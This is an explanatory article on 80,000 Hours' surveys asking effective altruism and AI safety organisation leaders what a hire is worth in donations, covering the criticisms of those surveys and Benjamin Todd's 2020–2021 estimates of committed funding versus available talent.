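# How many dollars a hire is worth: surveys of effective altruism and AI safety organisations

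## What the surveys asked and what leaders answered, 2016 to 2018

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around 2010, and its followers have since founded charities, research institutes and grantmaking bodies that work on global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them choose their careers with the same aim. Some choose earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Others choose direct work, which means working on a problem themselves, for instance at a charity or research institute.

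80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit, advises people on whether to work for an organisation or donate to it. A programmer who worries about AI, for example, can take a job at a safety institute, or stay at a software firm and send the institute $50,000 a year. Comparing the two requires putting a dollar value on the programmer's work. From 2016 on, 80,000 Hours tried to get such values from the organisations themselves. It asked their leaders for an indifference value, the amount in donations they would value as much as a hire. The institute should prefer the donations only if the programmer could give more than that amount.

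Most of the 2017 and 2018 answers came from the EA Leaders Forum, a yearly invitation-only meeting of senior EA staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that supports the movement, ran it for a few dozen people at a time and replaced it with a coordination forum in 2020, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Attendees of the Leaders Forum included executives, researchers and other experienced staff (Gertler 2019, *EA Leaders Forum*).

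### Talent gaps and funding gaps

The idea of asking leaders for such a number goes back to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who argued in 2015 that the movement focused too much on money and too little on skilled people. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, he called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a particular skill would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. In a funding-constrained cause, more money buys substantial progress. AI safety was one of his examples of a talent gap. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought the remaining good proposals needed, and Todd knew of other rich funders who saw too few capable researchers to fund.

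Todd suggested gauging the balance by asking a field's leaders how they would trade funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours had already tried this with four professors of biomedical research. For an "especially good researcher", the lowest answer was about £100,000 a year, and two of the four named sums in the millions.

### Three versions of the question

80,000 Hours reworded its question every year, so respondents had to imagine a different loss each time.

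| Survey | Which hire | What the respondent imagines | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | The last person hired | Not hiring them | Not stated |
| August 2017 | A typical recent senior or junior hire | The person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" | A further three years |
| June 2018 | A typical recent senior or junior hire | The person "having to stop working for you or anyone" | The next three years |

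The 2016 version, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), left unclear whether the donations meant a single payment or a yearly one, and whether the job would stay empty or go to the next applicant. The second ambiguity matters a lot because of what EA writers call replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the job nearly as well. A leader with a strong runner-up should give a small number if the runner-up gets the job, and a much larger one if nobody does.

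In the 2017 survey, leaders imagined that a hire had come onto the job market three years later than they really did. The organisation would miss the person's first three years, including the months of training, but could still hire them afterwards. In 2018, leaders imagined losing someone tomorrow who already knew the work and had the managers' trust. The organisation would then have to search for a replacement or do without.

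Both later versions include the words "or anyone", which means the person couldn't work for any other organisation either. A leader who cares about the world as a whole should therefore include in the loss whatever good the person would have done elsewhere. Probably not everyone did this. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) acknowledges that on some questions respondents considered only their own organisation when they were meant to consider the world.

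All three versions concern a hire the organisation had already made. By then it knew that the search had succeeded and had some idea how good the person was. That is retrospective value. Prospective value, meaning what an organisation can expect from setting out to hire someone, has to allow for searches that fail and recruits who turn out badly, and 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that it "could be quite a bit lower". A typical recent hire also need not resemble the marginal hire, the one additional person an organisation would take on. (Years later the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* split the matter into several separate questions.)

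80,000 Hours mixed up the two versions of the question in its own summaries. It described the 2017 result as the price of a recent hire disappearing for three years, and the 2018 result as the price of having the right person three years earlier. Each description is close to the question used in the other year. Leaders who filled in the form in a few minutes probably confused the two versions as well.

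### The answers

| Survey and hire | Answers | Mean | Median | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, last hire | 12 | $505,000 | $307,000 | not given | not given |
| 2017, senior | 24 | $8.2 million | $1.0 million | $500,000 | $19 million |
| 2017, junior | 23 | $1.3 million | $250,000 | $30,000 | $1.0 million |
| 2018, senior | 27 | $7.4 million | $3.0 million | $380,000 | $20 million |
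| 2018, junior | 26 | $1.05 million | $450,000 | $60,000 | $3.2 million |

The 2017 rows use the results as restated in the 2018 report. The original 80,000 Hours report, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), has the same medians but slightly lower means of $7.6 million for senior hires and $1.2 million for junior hires.

In March 2017, 80,000 Hours corrected its 2016 figures because respondents might have had either a single payment or a yearly one in mind. It replaced the mean with a range of $126,000 to $505,000 and the median with a range of $77,000 to $307,000. The lower ends are the original numbers divided by four, the number of years that someone in their late twenties typically stays in a job. Treating the median range as yearly values and multiplying by three, to match the later surveys, gives about $230,000 to $920,000. The ends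 of that range are close to the 2017 medians for junior and senior hires respectively. On this rough arithmetic, willingness to pay for good hires may not have risen over the year, though 80,000 Hours thought in 2017 that it most likely had.

The means are far above the medians because a few leaders gave very large answers. In 2017, removing one respondent's answer lowers the senior mean from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. Since there were 24 answers, that person must have valued a senior hire at around $100 million. 80,000 Hours looked into the answer, concluded that it was not an error, and published the mean both with and without it. The junior answers for 2017 are nearly as skewed. Their mean is above their 90th percentile, which can happen only if two or three of the 23 answers make up most of the total.

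Nine of the 27 leaders surveyed in 2018 said they would forgo $10 million or more to keep a recent senior hire for three years, so the high senior mean was not due to a single respondent. Seven of the 26 who answered for junior hires named at least $1 million. The senior figures may be high partly because typical senior roles in that survey were director of operations, director of research, and chief executive or founder. A leader who imagines losing the founder is putting a value on something close to the whole organisation. The junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer.

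80,000 Hours described the 2018 answers as very similar to those of 2017. That is fair for the means, but the median for senior hires tripled. The increase is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the wording had changed and the 90th percentile was about fifty times the 10th, so a few respondents could have moved the median a long way.

Even the median answers are large compared with salaries. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) put a typical salary at these organisations at under $100,000 a year. In principle, the sums in the answers are on top of salary, because an organisation that loses an employee for three years also stops paying them. The article also advised readers not to rely on the survey figures in career decisions.

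### Who answered

Thirty-eight people completed the 2017 survey and six declined, a response rate of 86%. In 2018, 37 people responded and 18 declined, a response rate of about two-thirds. Both times, 80,000 Hours collected most answers at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, California, and emailed other people to fill gaps. Some respondents did not answer the question about hires, partly because not all of them had an organisation to answer for.

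In 2017, eight of the 38 respondents came from organisations that worked on AI risk wholly or in part: three from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, two from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and one each from AI Impacts, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the AI company DeepMind. There were eight again in 2018, this time including one from OpenAI and one from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the AI safety field, had five respondents in 2017 and four in 2018. 80,000 Hours did not publish separate hire values for AI safety organisations, so the medians combine safety researchers' answers with those of careers advisers and charity evaluators.

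There were also fewer organisations than answers. Several organisations had two or three people respond, and 80,000 Hours included answers from three of its own staff each year.

In the comments under 80,000 Hours' *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, a forum post announcing the 2017 results, one respondent objected to the balance of the sample. They counted 14 respondents from organisations that build or study the movement, 12.5 from those concerned with the far future, 3 from poverty and 1.5 from animal welfare. (The halves come from an organisation that worked on two causes.) 80,000 Hours replied that it had looked for organisations with full-time staff that had helped found the movement, or whose founders or current leaders identified strongly with it. That rule left out the Against Malaria Foundation, which EA donors had long supported. The objection was mainly about how the survey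 ranked causes, but it applies to the dollar figures too. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can turn almost any donation into more nets, so its leaders would presumably have wanted far less money in exchange for a colleague.

### Other ways of asking

In addition to the trade-off question, 80,000 Hours asked organisations in 2016 to rate themselves on a scale from 1 (mainly talent-constrained) to 5 (mainly funding-constrained). The average was 2.1. Although the organisations saw talent as the greater constraint, their managers spent 12% of their time on fundraising and 9% on hiring. 80,000 Hours suggested that the organisations might be neglecting recruitment, or might believe that the right candidates did not exist.

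In the next two surveys, leaders rated talent and funding constraints separately from 0 to 4. In 2017 talent averaged 2.5 and funding 1.2, which the 2018 report restates as 2.6 and 1.1. In 2018 the averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding. Many organisations reported that neither constraint was heavy, and 80,000 Hours guessed that some were already the size they wanted to be, or lacked management capacity or good ideas.

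The most informative check is from 2017, when 18 leaders estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled instead. They expected somewhat more from doubling the applicants, with a median of 40% against 28% for funding and a mean of 48% against 36%. 80,000 Hours conceded that respondents may have understood a doubled pool in quite different ways.

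These percentages can be used to check the dollar figures. Suppose an organisation has a budget of $1 million a year. Doubling its funding would add $3 million over three years and, by the median answer, 28% more good. If every dollar counts equally, $1 million adds about 9%. A leader there who values a senior hire at $1 million is therefore crediting that person with roughly a tenth of what the organisation achieves, which is plausible on a staff of ten. A leader who answers $10 million is crediting the same person with over 90%, which makes sense only if the organisation is much bigger or has far less use for extra money than the median respondent claimed.

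Some leaders thought money was of little use for finding staff. 80,000 Hours invited leaders in 2017 to comment on what they would do if they tried to spend more on attracting people. One estimated that a 50% pay rise might increase hiring by 10% but would raise total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need the same rise. Another wrote that suitable candidates "just don't really exist." Others mentioned pay limits set by their host institution, resentment among existing staff, and the time needed to train and come to trust new hires.

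### What Open Philanthropy should pay

In 2018, 80,000 Hours added a question that comes closer to the AI safety job market. It asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add a person with certain abilities to the EA community. Eighteen people answered, the fewest for any question in the survey. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its job advertisement *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation* puts its grants since 2014 at over $4 billion.

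For someone able to get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, the median answer was $2.5 million and the mean was $3.3 million, with a 10th percentile of $350,000 and a 90th of $8.2 million. The median for someone able to join an AI strategy team at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute was $1.4 million. For someone who could become a senior security staffer working on AI in the US government, the median was $2.5 million but the mean was $11.8 million, so at least one respondent must have named a very large sum. (That row is unlabelled in the published table but can be identified by its place in the list.) Two profiles less connected to AI, a biosecurity policy researcher and a China specialist, were valued at about $1 million each.

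80,000 Hours expected these sums to be higher than the hire values, because the person would join for good rather than for three years. How much higher depends on how steeply leaders discount the future. In the same survey, leaders said how many years from now two good hires would be worth the same to them as one today. The median was two years, which implies a discount rate of about 41% a year. At that rate, the first three years make up about 65% of the value of a long career, so $2.5 million for a permanent safety researcher corresponds to roughly $1.6 million for three years. That falls between the 2018 medians for a junior and a senior hire, which seems about right for a researcher. The agreement should not count for much, however, because 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about the discount question. Some respondents put little value on the second person only because they had no job for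 them.

A further problem with the unit is that the value of $2.5 million of Open Philanthropy's money depends on what it would otherwise have bought, which the question did not specify. 80,000 Hours pointed out that one respondent might picture a cut in that year's grants for EA and long-term causes, while another might picture the funder's last dollar, which could be a global health grant thirty years away. Someone who thinks little of that last grant could name a huge sum without thinking especially highly of the researcher. Respondents also had to make their own guesses about replaceability, because being able to get a job at DeepMind does not show who would have had the job otherwise.

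## From dollar figures to career advice, and the objections of 2018 and 2019

80,000 Hours used the survey figures to advise people on their careers. In 2017 it told readers that many staff at the surveyed organisations were probably doing far more good than they could by earning to give. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An organisation would give up $X in donations to keep a recent hire.
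2. A new hire would add about as much as a recent one.
3. Donations to these organisations are among the best a donor can make.
4. Most people could not donate $X.

If all four hold, someone who suits the job does more good by taking it than by donating. The programmer who could send a safety institute $50,000 a year would give $150,000 over three years, well below the $250,000 that the median leader in 2017 thought a junior hire was worth. On these numbers, the programmer should apply for a job at the institute, and only someone who could give more than about $83,000 a year should stay at the software firm.

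80,000 Hours attached conditions. The candidate had to be an excellent fit, because an organisation won't pay much extra for someone only slightly better than the next applicant. They needed an offer from one of the more talent-constrained organisations, preferably for a senior job, and they shouldn't need much selection or training. 80,000 Hours also saw "huge value in finding out" whether someone might be a good fit, and told people who were a good fit that the job was likely their highest-impact option.

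Hardly anyone disputed that most people can't donate millions. The arguments of 2018 and 2019 were about the rest.

### Whether the answers were accurate

As far as 80,000 Hours could tell, most leaders had thought about their answers for a couple of minutes, and it saw little reason to expect their guesses to be right on average. In 2017, many respondents answered one of the trickier questions with 1/x when they meant x.

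80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that getting similar results again made it more confident in the 2017 survey. The repeat should have added little confidence, because the 2018 survey went to many of the same people. They may well have read the published 2017 results, and any bias in their first answers could have carried over.

Leaders also had reasons to give high figures, since these make both their hires and their own work look valuable. And it is easier to picture a particular colleague leaving than to picture how the organisation would adapt, or what it might do with an extra million dollars. 80,000 Hours also listed reasons the estimates might be too low. A high figure is awkward to give and could put donors off, and leaders may forget that a junior hire can grow into a manager or later do useful work elsewhere. On balance, it thought mistakes were probably pushing the estimates up.

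The question's wording may have pushed the answers up further. It asked how much compensation leaders would need, although 80,000 Hours published the 2017 answers under the heading "Willingness to pay to bring forward hires". Economists distinguish willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to get a thing, from willingness to accept, the least they would take to part with it. A person's budget limits only the first. In experiments, people generally ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it. A charity with $2 million in the bank cannot pay $10 million for a researcher, but its director can sincerely answer that only $10 million would make up for losing one.

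Nobody raised this in the comments on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), a forum post in which 80,000 Hours answered critics of the survey. 80,000 Hours briefly addressed it in a 2019 appendix, noting that people value losses and gains differently and that a better question would compare like with like.

Critics on the EA Forum focused more on how the organisations behaved. They asked why organisations that valued a junior hire at hundreds of thousands of dollars hired so slowly and turned away people who looked qualified. Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the nonprofit Rethink Charity, wrote in October 2018, in the comments under *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), that he had had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants as well. He was limited by money, management capacity and the risk of growing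 too fast, and he saw no need to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages giving to fight poverty, reported that his organisation was also short of money, not candidates.

80,000 Hours replied that small organisations are right to hire slowly. The groups in the survey mostly had fewer than 30 staff and had hired perhaps 30 to 50 people between them in the past year. New staff need training and supervision, and a single bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. An organisation with three openings a year might therefore gain a lot from a better candidate for one of them, but still reject the fourth-best applicant even if that person is very able.

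This reconciles the figures with the behaviour, but it weakens the career argument. If the number of openings is fixed, one more good applicant adds only the difference between what they would contribute and what whoever would otherwise have had the job would. One commenter went further and said that if neither money nor applicants could make these organisations grow faster, people should do something else.

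To show that values in the millions were possible, 80,000 Hours used the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its staff of about 25 directed around $100 million a year to the charities they recommended, or $4 million per employee. If a new researcher made the recommendations 3% better, that would be worth $3 million a year, or $9 million over three years. Subtracting a salary of $100,000 a year and managers' time valued at $1 million a year leaves $5.7 million. If the improvement were only 1%, the researcher wouldn't cover those costs. 80,000 Hours assumed "a few percent" and warned that these were not its real estimates. The example makes a figure of $5 million believable for an organisation that directs $100 million a year of other people's money, but most of the surveyed organisations did not do this kind of work.

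### From past hires to new ones

Even an accurate answer gives only the retrospective value of someone already hired and trained. The 80,000 Hours staff member who wrote the question defended this choice in the comments under the organisation's post, arguing that leaders know how they feel today about a past hire. If asked what they had expected before hiring the person, they might instead answer using what they had learned since. Forecasting the value of the next hire is also hard, because nobody knows how well the search will go. But the staff member had come to think the framing was "probably a mistake", because retrospective and prospective value differed much more than most readers realised.

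80,000 Hours still considered the figures most relevant to someone with a job offer. Alex Gordon-Brown, a commenter who had worked on recruiting outside the movement, disagreed. He argued that when an organisation makes an offer, it has only assessed the candidate. It still has to train them, build trust and find out whether they are any good, none of which it has to do for a donor. The question's author guessed that about half the costs had been incurred by then, and 80,000 Hours added a line to the post conceding that the figures would be inflated even for people with offers.

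The author also argued that donors don't avoid these costs, since an organisation that spends their money on new staff has to recruit and train them. Gordon-Brown doubted that the money would go to new staff, because organisations already growing as fast as they dared would be more likely to spend it on higher salaries, advertising or grants to others.

Benjamin Todd then offered a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and does $10 million worth of good, and one more hire would add $1 million worth of good. That is only 10% more, so the managers may have better things to do than recruit, which would explain the slow hiring. The hire would still be worth $1 million, far more than most people could donate.

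Gordon-Brown replied that the million was not all extra. If the managers could have produced $950,000 of value in the time the new person takes up, the hire adds only $50,000, and an applicant who could have donated $100,000 should have done that instead. If the managers could have produced more than $1 million in that time, the hire is a net loss.

Todd objected that if you subtract every opportunity cost, every action except the best one comes out at zero or below, which makes the numbers confusing. Gordon-Brown answered that he was subtracting only one, the managers' time. Their time matters because they could spend it on other projects that don't require an applicant to give up earning and donating.

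Todd agreed that applicants should use a lower figure than the survey's, but only to allow for the time spent recruiting them. He thought leaders would mostly have subtracted the cost of supervision already. He assumed that recruiting takes a month of senior staff time, worth five months of a junior's, and so estimated the reduction for a junior hire over three years at 5/36, or 14%. Gordon-Brown was not persuaded, and he was probably right. A few months later 80,000 Hours itself wrote that leaders could very easily have forgotten about managers' time, in which case 14% is much too small a correction.

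Its own example from 2019 shows how much this cost matters. Suppose managing any new hire takes $100,000 of a manager's time each year, and three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year. After subtracting the cost of management, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but adds five times as much, and the organisation gains nothing by hiring the third, who produces nearly as much as the second. This is a good explanation of why organisations turn away able people, but it doesn't explain answers in the millions, because the gap between the top two is still $40,000 a year, or $120,000 over three years.

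### Valuable staff or unneeded money

An indifference value depends on both how much good the hire does and how much good the organisation could do with another dollar. Suppose two institutes have equally useful researchers. The first can put every extra dollar to good use, and its director would want $300,000 to make up for losing a researcher. The second can raise money whenever it needs to, so an extra dollar does only a tenth as much good there, and its director should ask for $3 million for the same loss.

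80,000 Hours accepted that this could be happening. In theory, a leader with too much money should have imagined giving the surplus to a better use, which would have kept the figure down. But the question was about compensation for the organisation, and 80,000 Hours doubted that every leader had considered giving the money away. If some hadn't, the answers mostly reflect how little some organisations needed donations.

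This is a problem for the career argument, which depends both on the figures being high and on donations to these organisations being among the best available. Easy fundraising raises the figures by making those donations less useful. The programmer might then be right not to donate to the institute, but that is no reason to work there, because many other projects could use the money. 80,000 Hours drew the same conclusion in 2019 and told people choosing between working for an organisation and donating to it to consider giving to projects in greater need of money.

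### Who would have had the job otherwise

In the thread where Hurford had described his hiring, Gordon-Brown gave an example of replaceability. One candidate would produce $500,000 of value a year after all costs, and the runner-up $400,000. The organisation gains $100,000 a year if the better candidate applies, so it shouldn't give up more than that in donations to attract them.

The better candidate's application gains the world $100,000 plus the value of whatever the runner-up does instead. If the runner-up finds other work that is nearly as useful, the total gain is close to $500,000. If they do nothing of comparable value, it is only $100,000. Someone who could donate $150,000 a year would therefore do more good by taking the job in the first case and by continuing to donate in the second.

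Gordon-Brown thought that people in the movement, himself included, had usually assumed the optimistic case. On that assumption, Hurford could be right not to pay for more applicants while 80,000 Hours was right to encourage them. But he now thought the runner-up would probably be unemployed for a while, or would keep an ordinary job and donate far less than the sums leaders talked about. Hurford agreed, and worried about people who narrowly miss one job after another.

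80,000 Hours argued in 2019 that the best candidate is often far better than the next one. Some productivity researchers claimed hundredfold differences in scientists' output, and an organisation that hires a couple of people a year picks from the extreme end of its pool, where the gaps between one candidate and the next are widest. A large gap makes replaceability matter less, but only if the employer can see it before hiring. Luke Muehlhauser, describing Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts, wrote that in most cases it had no good idea who would suit the job until about two months into a paid trial. If the employer couldn't tell the candidates apart before then, applicants could hardly have known whether they were the exceptional one.

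*A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, an essay by a reader who had followed 80,000 Hours' advice for years, summarises Open Philanthropy's account of the same search. Open Philanthropy wanted five analysts and received more than 100 strong applications from people who shared its aims. After work tests, it interviewed 59 of them, offered 17 a three-month trial and hired five. So up to twelve people may have worked there for as long as three months without getting a permanent job. That November, the Effective Altruism Foundation received 66 applications in two weeks for two posts.

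The essay's writer had taken a year-long data science course and was about to retrain in statistics for a research job, believing that organisations badly needed people. An applicant whose account had become the EA Forum's most upvoted post had also thought the movement was desperate for staff. A commenter under 80,000 Hours' post had warned of this in 2018, imagining a 23-year-old management consultant who quits a promising career on such advice and becomes a perennial applicant. Others in the thread worried that repeated rejection would drive good people away from the movement, although one unsuccessful applicant wrote that the work tests had taught them a lot and that most of their rejections had been worth it.

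### Changes to the advice and to the question

In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, first published in November 2018, 80,000 Hours called the growing confusion over the term "partly our fault". It explained that problems are rarely short of talent in general and more often short of people with specific skills. In April 2019 it put a notice above the 2017 and 2018 survey reports, warning that they could mislead anyone who didn't also read the clarification.

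The following month, 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on the numbers and recommended considering how much good an organisation does, how well they fit the role and what they would learn there. It added that the surveyed organisations had only about 20 to 40 openings a year between them and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, sometimes far fewer. For reasons other than the survey, it still thought that at least some jobs at these organisations did a great deal of good. It also still encouraged people to apply if they had a backup plan, because it knew of successful candidates who had almost not applied.

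It also drafted a new question. A leader is about to make a junior or senior hire when a genie appears with two offers. The genie can create a new applicant who is better than the next-best applicant by the same margin as the leader's last hire seemed to be during assessment. Or it can distribute $X among any organisations or people the leader names, to do as much good as possible. The leader has to say what value of X would make the two offers equally good.

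The draft deals with most of the objections. Both offers are gains, the new person is only as good as they look before being hired, and the money can go wherever it does the most good. The leader also has to consider the person's whole career, not just three years of it. But the draft doesn't specify what happens to the next-best applicant, so leaders would still have to guess about the issue that had changed Gordon-Brown's mind. 80,000 Hours had not tested the question and feared that making it more complicated would make the answers less reliable.

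Behar wanted to drop the exercise altogether. In a May 2019 comment under 80,000 Hours' post, he proposed that the survey instead ask how hard organisations found it to fill jobs, and how their pay compared with pay at companies, other nonprofits and other EA organisations. He also suggested asking whether higher salaries or more spending on recruiting would help. Leaders make decisions about pay all the time, and anyone can compare their answers with market wages.

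Pay matters here because whether there is a shortage depends on the price offered. A friend who gave feedback on *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* compared it to onions, which may be unavailable at 10 rupees a kilo but which traders will import at a higher price. An organisation that can't find researchers and can't afford to offer more is short of money as much as talent. Some organisations may not have wanted to offer more. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* blames this on a habit of treating willingness to work for little as a sign of being right for the job.

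The answers to Behar's questions would have been more useful to the programmer than a dollar value, because they would have indicated whether an institute needed another applicant. It probably doesn't if it fills its jobs easily at below-market pay, and probably does if it offers generous salaries and still can't find anyone.

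## New surveys and the funding overhang debate, 2019 to 2022

The published results of the 2019 Leaders Forum survey include no dollar value for a hire. The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours sent the survey to 56 invitees around the start of July, and 33 answered. Leaders again rated how constrained they were by funding and by talent, this time on a scale of 1 to 5. According to the published summary, the ratings had changed very little since 2018, when the averages, converted to the new scale, were 3.8 for talent and 2.5 for funding.

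The new talent scale separated a shortage of good candidates from a shortage of people to manage them, which the dollar question had mixed together. An organisation belonged at 1 if it could hire many outstanding candidates given enough money or enough capacity to absorb them, so an institute with plenty of good applicants but nobody to manage them did not count as short of talent. When leaders described their other constraints, they named management and onboarding capacity far more often than anything else. One organisation could have hired more researchers if it had been able to supervise them better, and another had frozen hiring because it had no permanent chief executive. These answers support Gordon-Brown's argument from the year before that managers' time is a large part of the cost of a new employee.

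The organisers had invited Rethink Charity to earlier forums but left it out in 2019, so the survey missed an employer whose co-founder had publicly said he was short of money but not applicants. The Centre for Effective Altruism's director later conceded that the attendees were people his staff thought it useful to bring together, not a definitive list of the movement's leaders.

*CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020) records that 30 people attended the meeting's successor, the Virtual Coordination Forum, and discussed the movement's target audience and its relationship to longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a priority). The review gives no dollar value for a hire, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere that year.

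Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) returned to the older figures that November in an 80,000 Hours podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. They treated them as one of several signs that skilled people were scarcer than money. Todd repeated the caution that the figures applied only to people already hired and trained.

He also thought the shortage had changed. In about 2012 the movement needed money. 80,000 Hours was paying salaries of £15,000, so $100,000 would have covered four people. Once Open Philanthropy began giving on a large scale, around 2016, the movement needed talented people of almost any kind. By 2020 it needed specific skills, along with organisations able to select, train and manage newcomers. A recent graduate without special training probably found it harder to get a job then than in 2016.

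Todd used the term "funding overhang" to mean that committed money had grown faster than the number of people able to use it. In the podcast he guessed that the overhang had shrunk. The number of people was growing by about 30% a year, enough to nearly triple it in four years, and the money had not grown as fast.

### Todd's 2021 estimate

By July 2021 he had changed his mind. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* he added up the money that donors had committed to the movement's causes and compared its growth with growth in the number of people involved. He warned that most of the figures were off-the-cuff estimates.

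| Donors | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Dustin Moskovitz's $25 billion fortune |
| Founders of FTX | 16.5 | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's $16.2 billion fortune |
| GiveWell donors other than Good Ventures | 3.3 | Present value of $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Guess |
| Founders Pledge | 0.8 | 25% of the $3.1 billion that entrepreneurs had pledged |
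| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, assuming 80% drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna fund Open Philanthropy's grants through their foundation, Good Ventures. Bankman-Fried had started FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. He had heard the case for earning to give at a student event at MIT in 2012 and acted on it.

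Todd thought the total could easily be off by $10 billion. (One line seems to contain a slip, since $100 million a year is worth $2.5 billion at the 4% discount rate he used, not $3.3 billion.) For 2015 he put the total at about $10 billion, mostly Moskovitz's money, so the funds had grown 4.6-fold, or about 37% a year. Much of the growth was recent. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies had boomed, Moskovitz's software company Asana had gone public, and investors had just valued FTX at $18 billion. FTX made up nearly half of the $36 billion increase.

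The number of people was harder to estimate. In a 2019 survey of the movement's members, about 900 respondents rated their engagement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Researchers estimated that 40% of these highly engaged members had filled in the survey, which implies a total of about 2,300. Including everyone who answered 3 raised the estimate to 6,500, and growth of 14% brought it to about 7,400 for 2020. That growth rate was half what Todd had assumed in the podcast, and he thought the number might not have grown at all.

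He illustrated what this meant for the overhang with "semi-made-up numbers". In 2015, $10 billion could pay out 2% a year indefinitely, or $200 million. If EA donors employed 30% of 2,500 people at $100,000 each, they would spend $75 million and leave $125 million a year unused. In 2021, $50 billion could pay out $1 billion a year, while employing 30% of 7,500 people would cost $225 million. The unused income would be $775 million, about six times as much, although the number of people had only tripled.

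Spending had grown much more slowly than the funds. Todd put it at about $420 million a year, up from perhaps $160 million in 2015. That is growth of 21% a year, roughly the same rate as the number of people. Donors were spending about 1% of the committed money each year, while the median answer at the 2020 leaders' meeting was that they should spend 3%. Open Philanthropy had held its grants steady since 2017 to build up its staff. So the overhang had grown mainly because donors' investments were worth more, and an organisation looking for a grant in 2021 might not have noticed the change.

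### How more money raises the value of a hire

Todd concluded that the overhang made certain people even more valuable than in 2015, especially those who could think of large projects, run them or decide which ones to fund. He would typically prefer one more such person who suited the job to one more donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. For junior and supporting roles, such as research assistants and machine learning engineers, he put the equivalent donation at $400,000 to $4 million a year.

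These figures are far above the survey answers. The 2018 medians were $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one over three years, or $1 million and $150,000 a year. Todd's figures are also his own judgement of what the whole movement should prefer, whereas the survey answers came from employers and concerned people they had already hired.

Some of the difference could come from an extra dollar doing less good than before. 80,000 Hours had considered in 2019 whether easy fundraising was inflating the survey answers, and a funding overhang would have the same effect across the whole movement. Suppose a researcher is worth $1 million a year in donations. If a rich donor then funds the best remaining projects, so that the next dollar does half as much good, the same researcher doing the same work is worth $2 million a year.

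Work in some jobs also becomes more useful. A grantmaker with $100 million to grant can do more good than one with $10 million, and Todd mainly had such roles in mind. But an engineer's experiments don't become more informative when a donor's shares go up, so a higher dollar value for the engineer mostly means that donations have become less useful.

Todd called FTX's success arguably "a huge vindication" of earning to give, but thought the extra money made the strategy less valuable for the next person to try it. He encouraged people already earning to give to consider switching. When a commenter on the EA Forum asked whether this applied even to someone earning over $1 million a year who could get only entry-level work, Todd said the short answer was yes, if their income was unlikely to grow much further. He recommended that they spend several months exploring other jobs, without quitting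 their current one if possible.

On these figures, applying looks like an easy decision for the programmer who could donate $50,000 a year. Even at the bottom of Todd's range for supporting roles, a one-in-eight chance of getting such a job and being good at it would be worth as much as the donations. Todd estimated that 80,000 Hours' job board listed about 240 supporting roles a year in its top problem areas, and that perhaps 1,000 early-career members wanted that kind of work.

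The comparison also assumes that the programmer would add to the movement's output and not just displace the runner-up. Todd told another commenter that his figures already allowed for this. He wrote that most organisations would create a new post for anyone clearly above their standard. This claim is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' defence of slow hiring in 2018, or with the shortage of managers that leaders reported in 2019.

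### Committed money and available money

In a talk at a London conference in October 2021, published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd withdrew the word "overhang". He had once confused people by calling the movement talent-constrained, which wrongly made it sound easy to get a job, and "overhang" had wrongly made it sound easy to get funding. In an explanation published with the talk, he wrote that using the term "was probably a mistake".

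He explained that donors had plenty of money for projects that met a very high standard. In global health, that standard was roughly the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell rated as 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. In longtermist work, funders hoped for projects at least ten times as effective as research into green energy. A new charity might have to aim ten times higher still, because early estimates tend to shrink.

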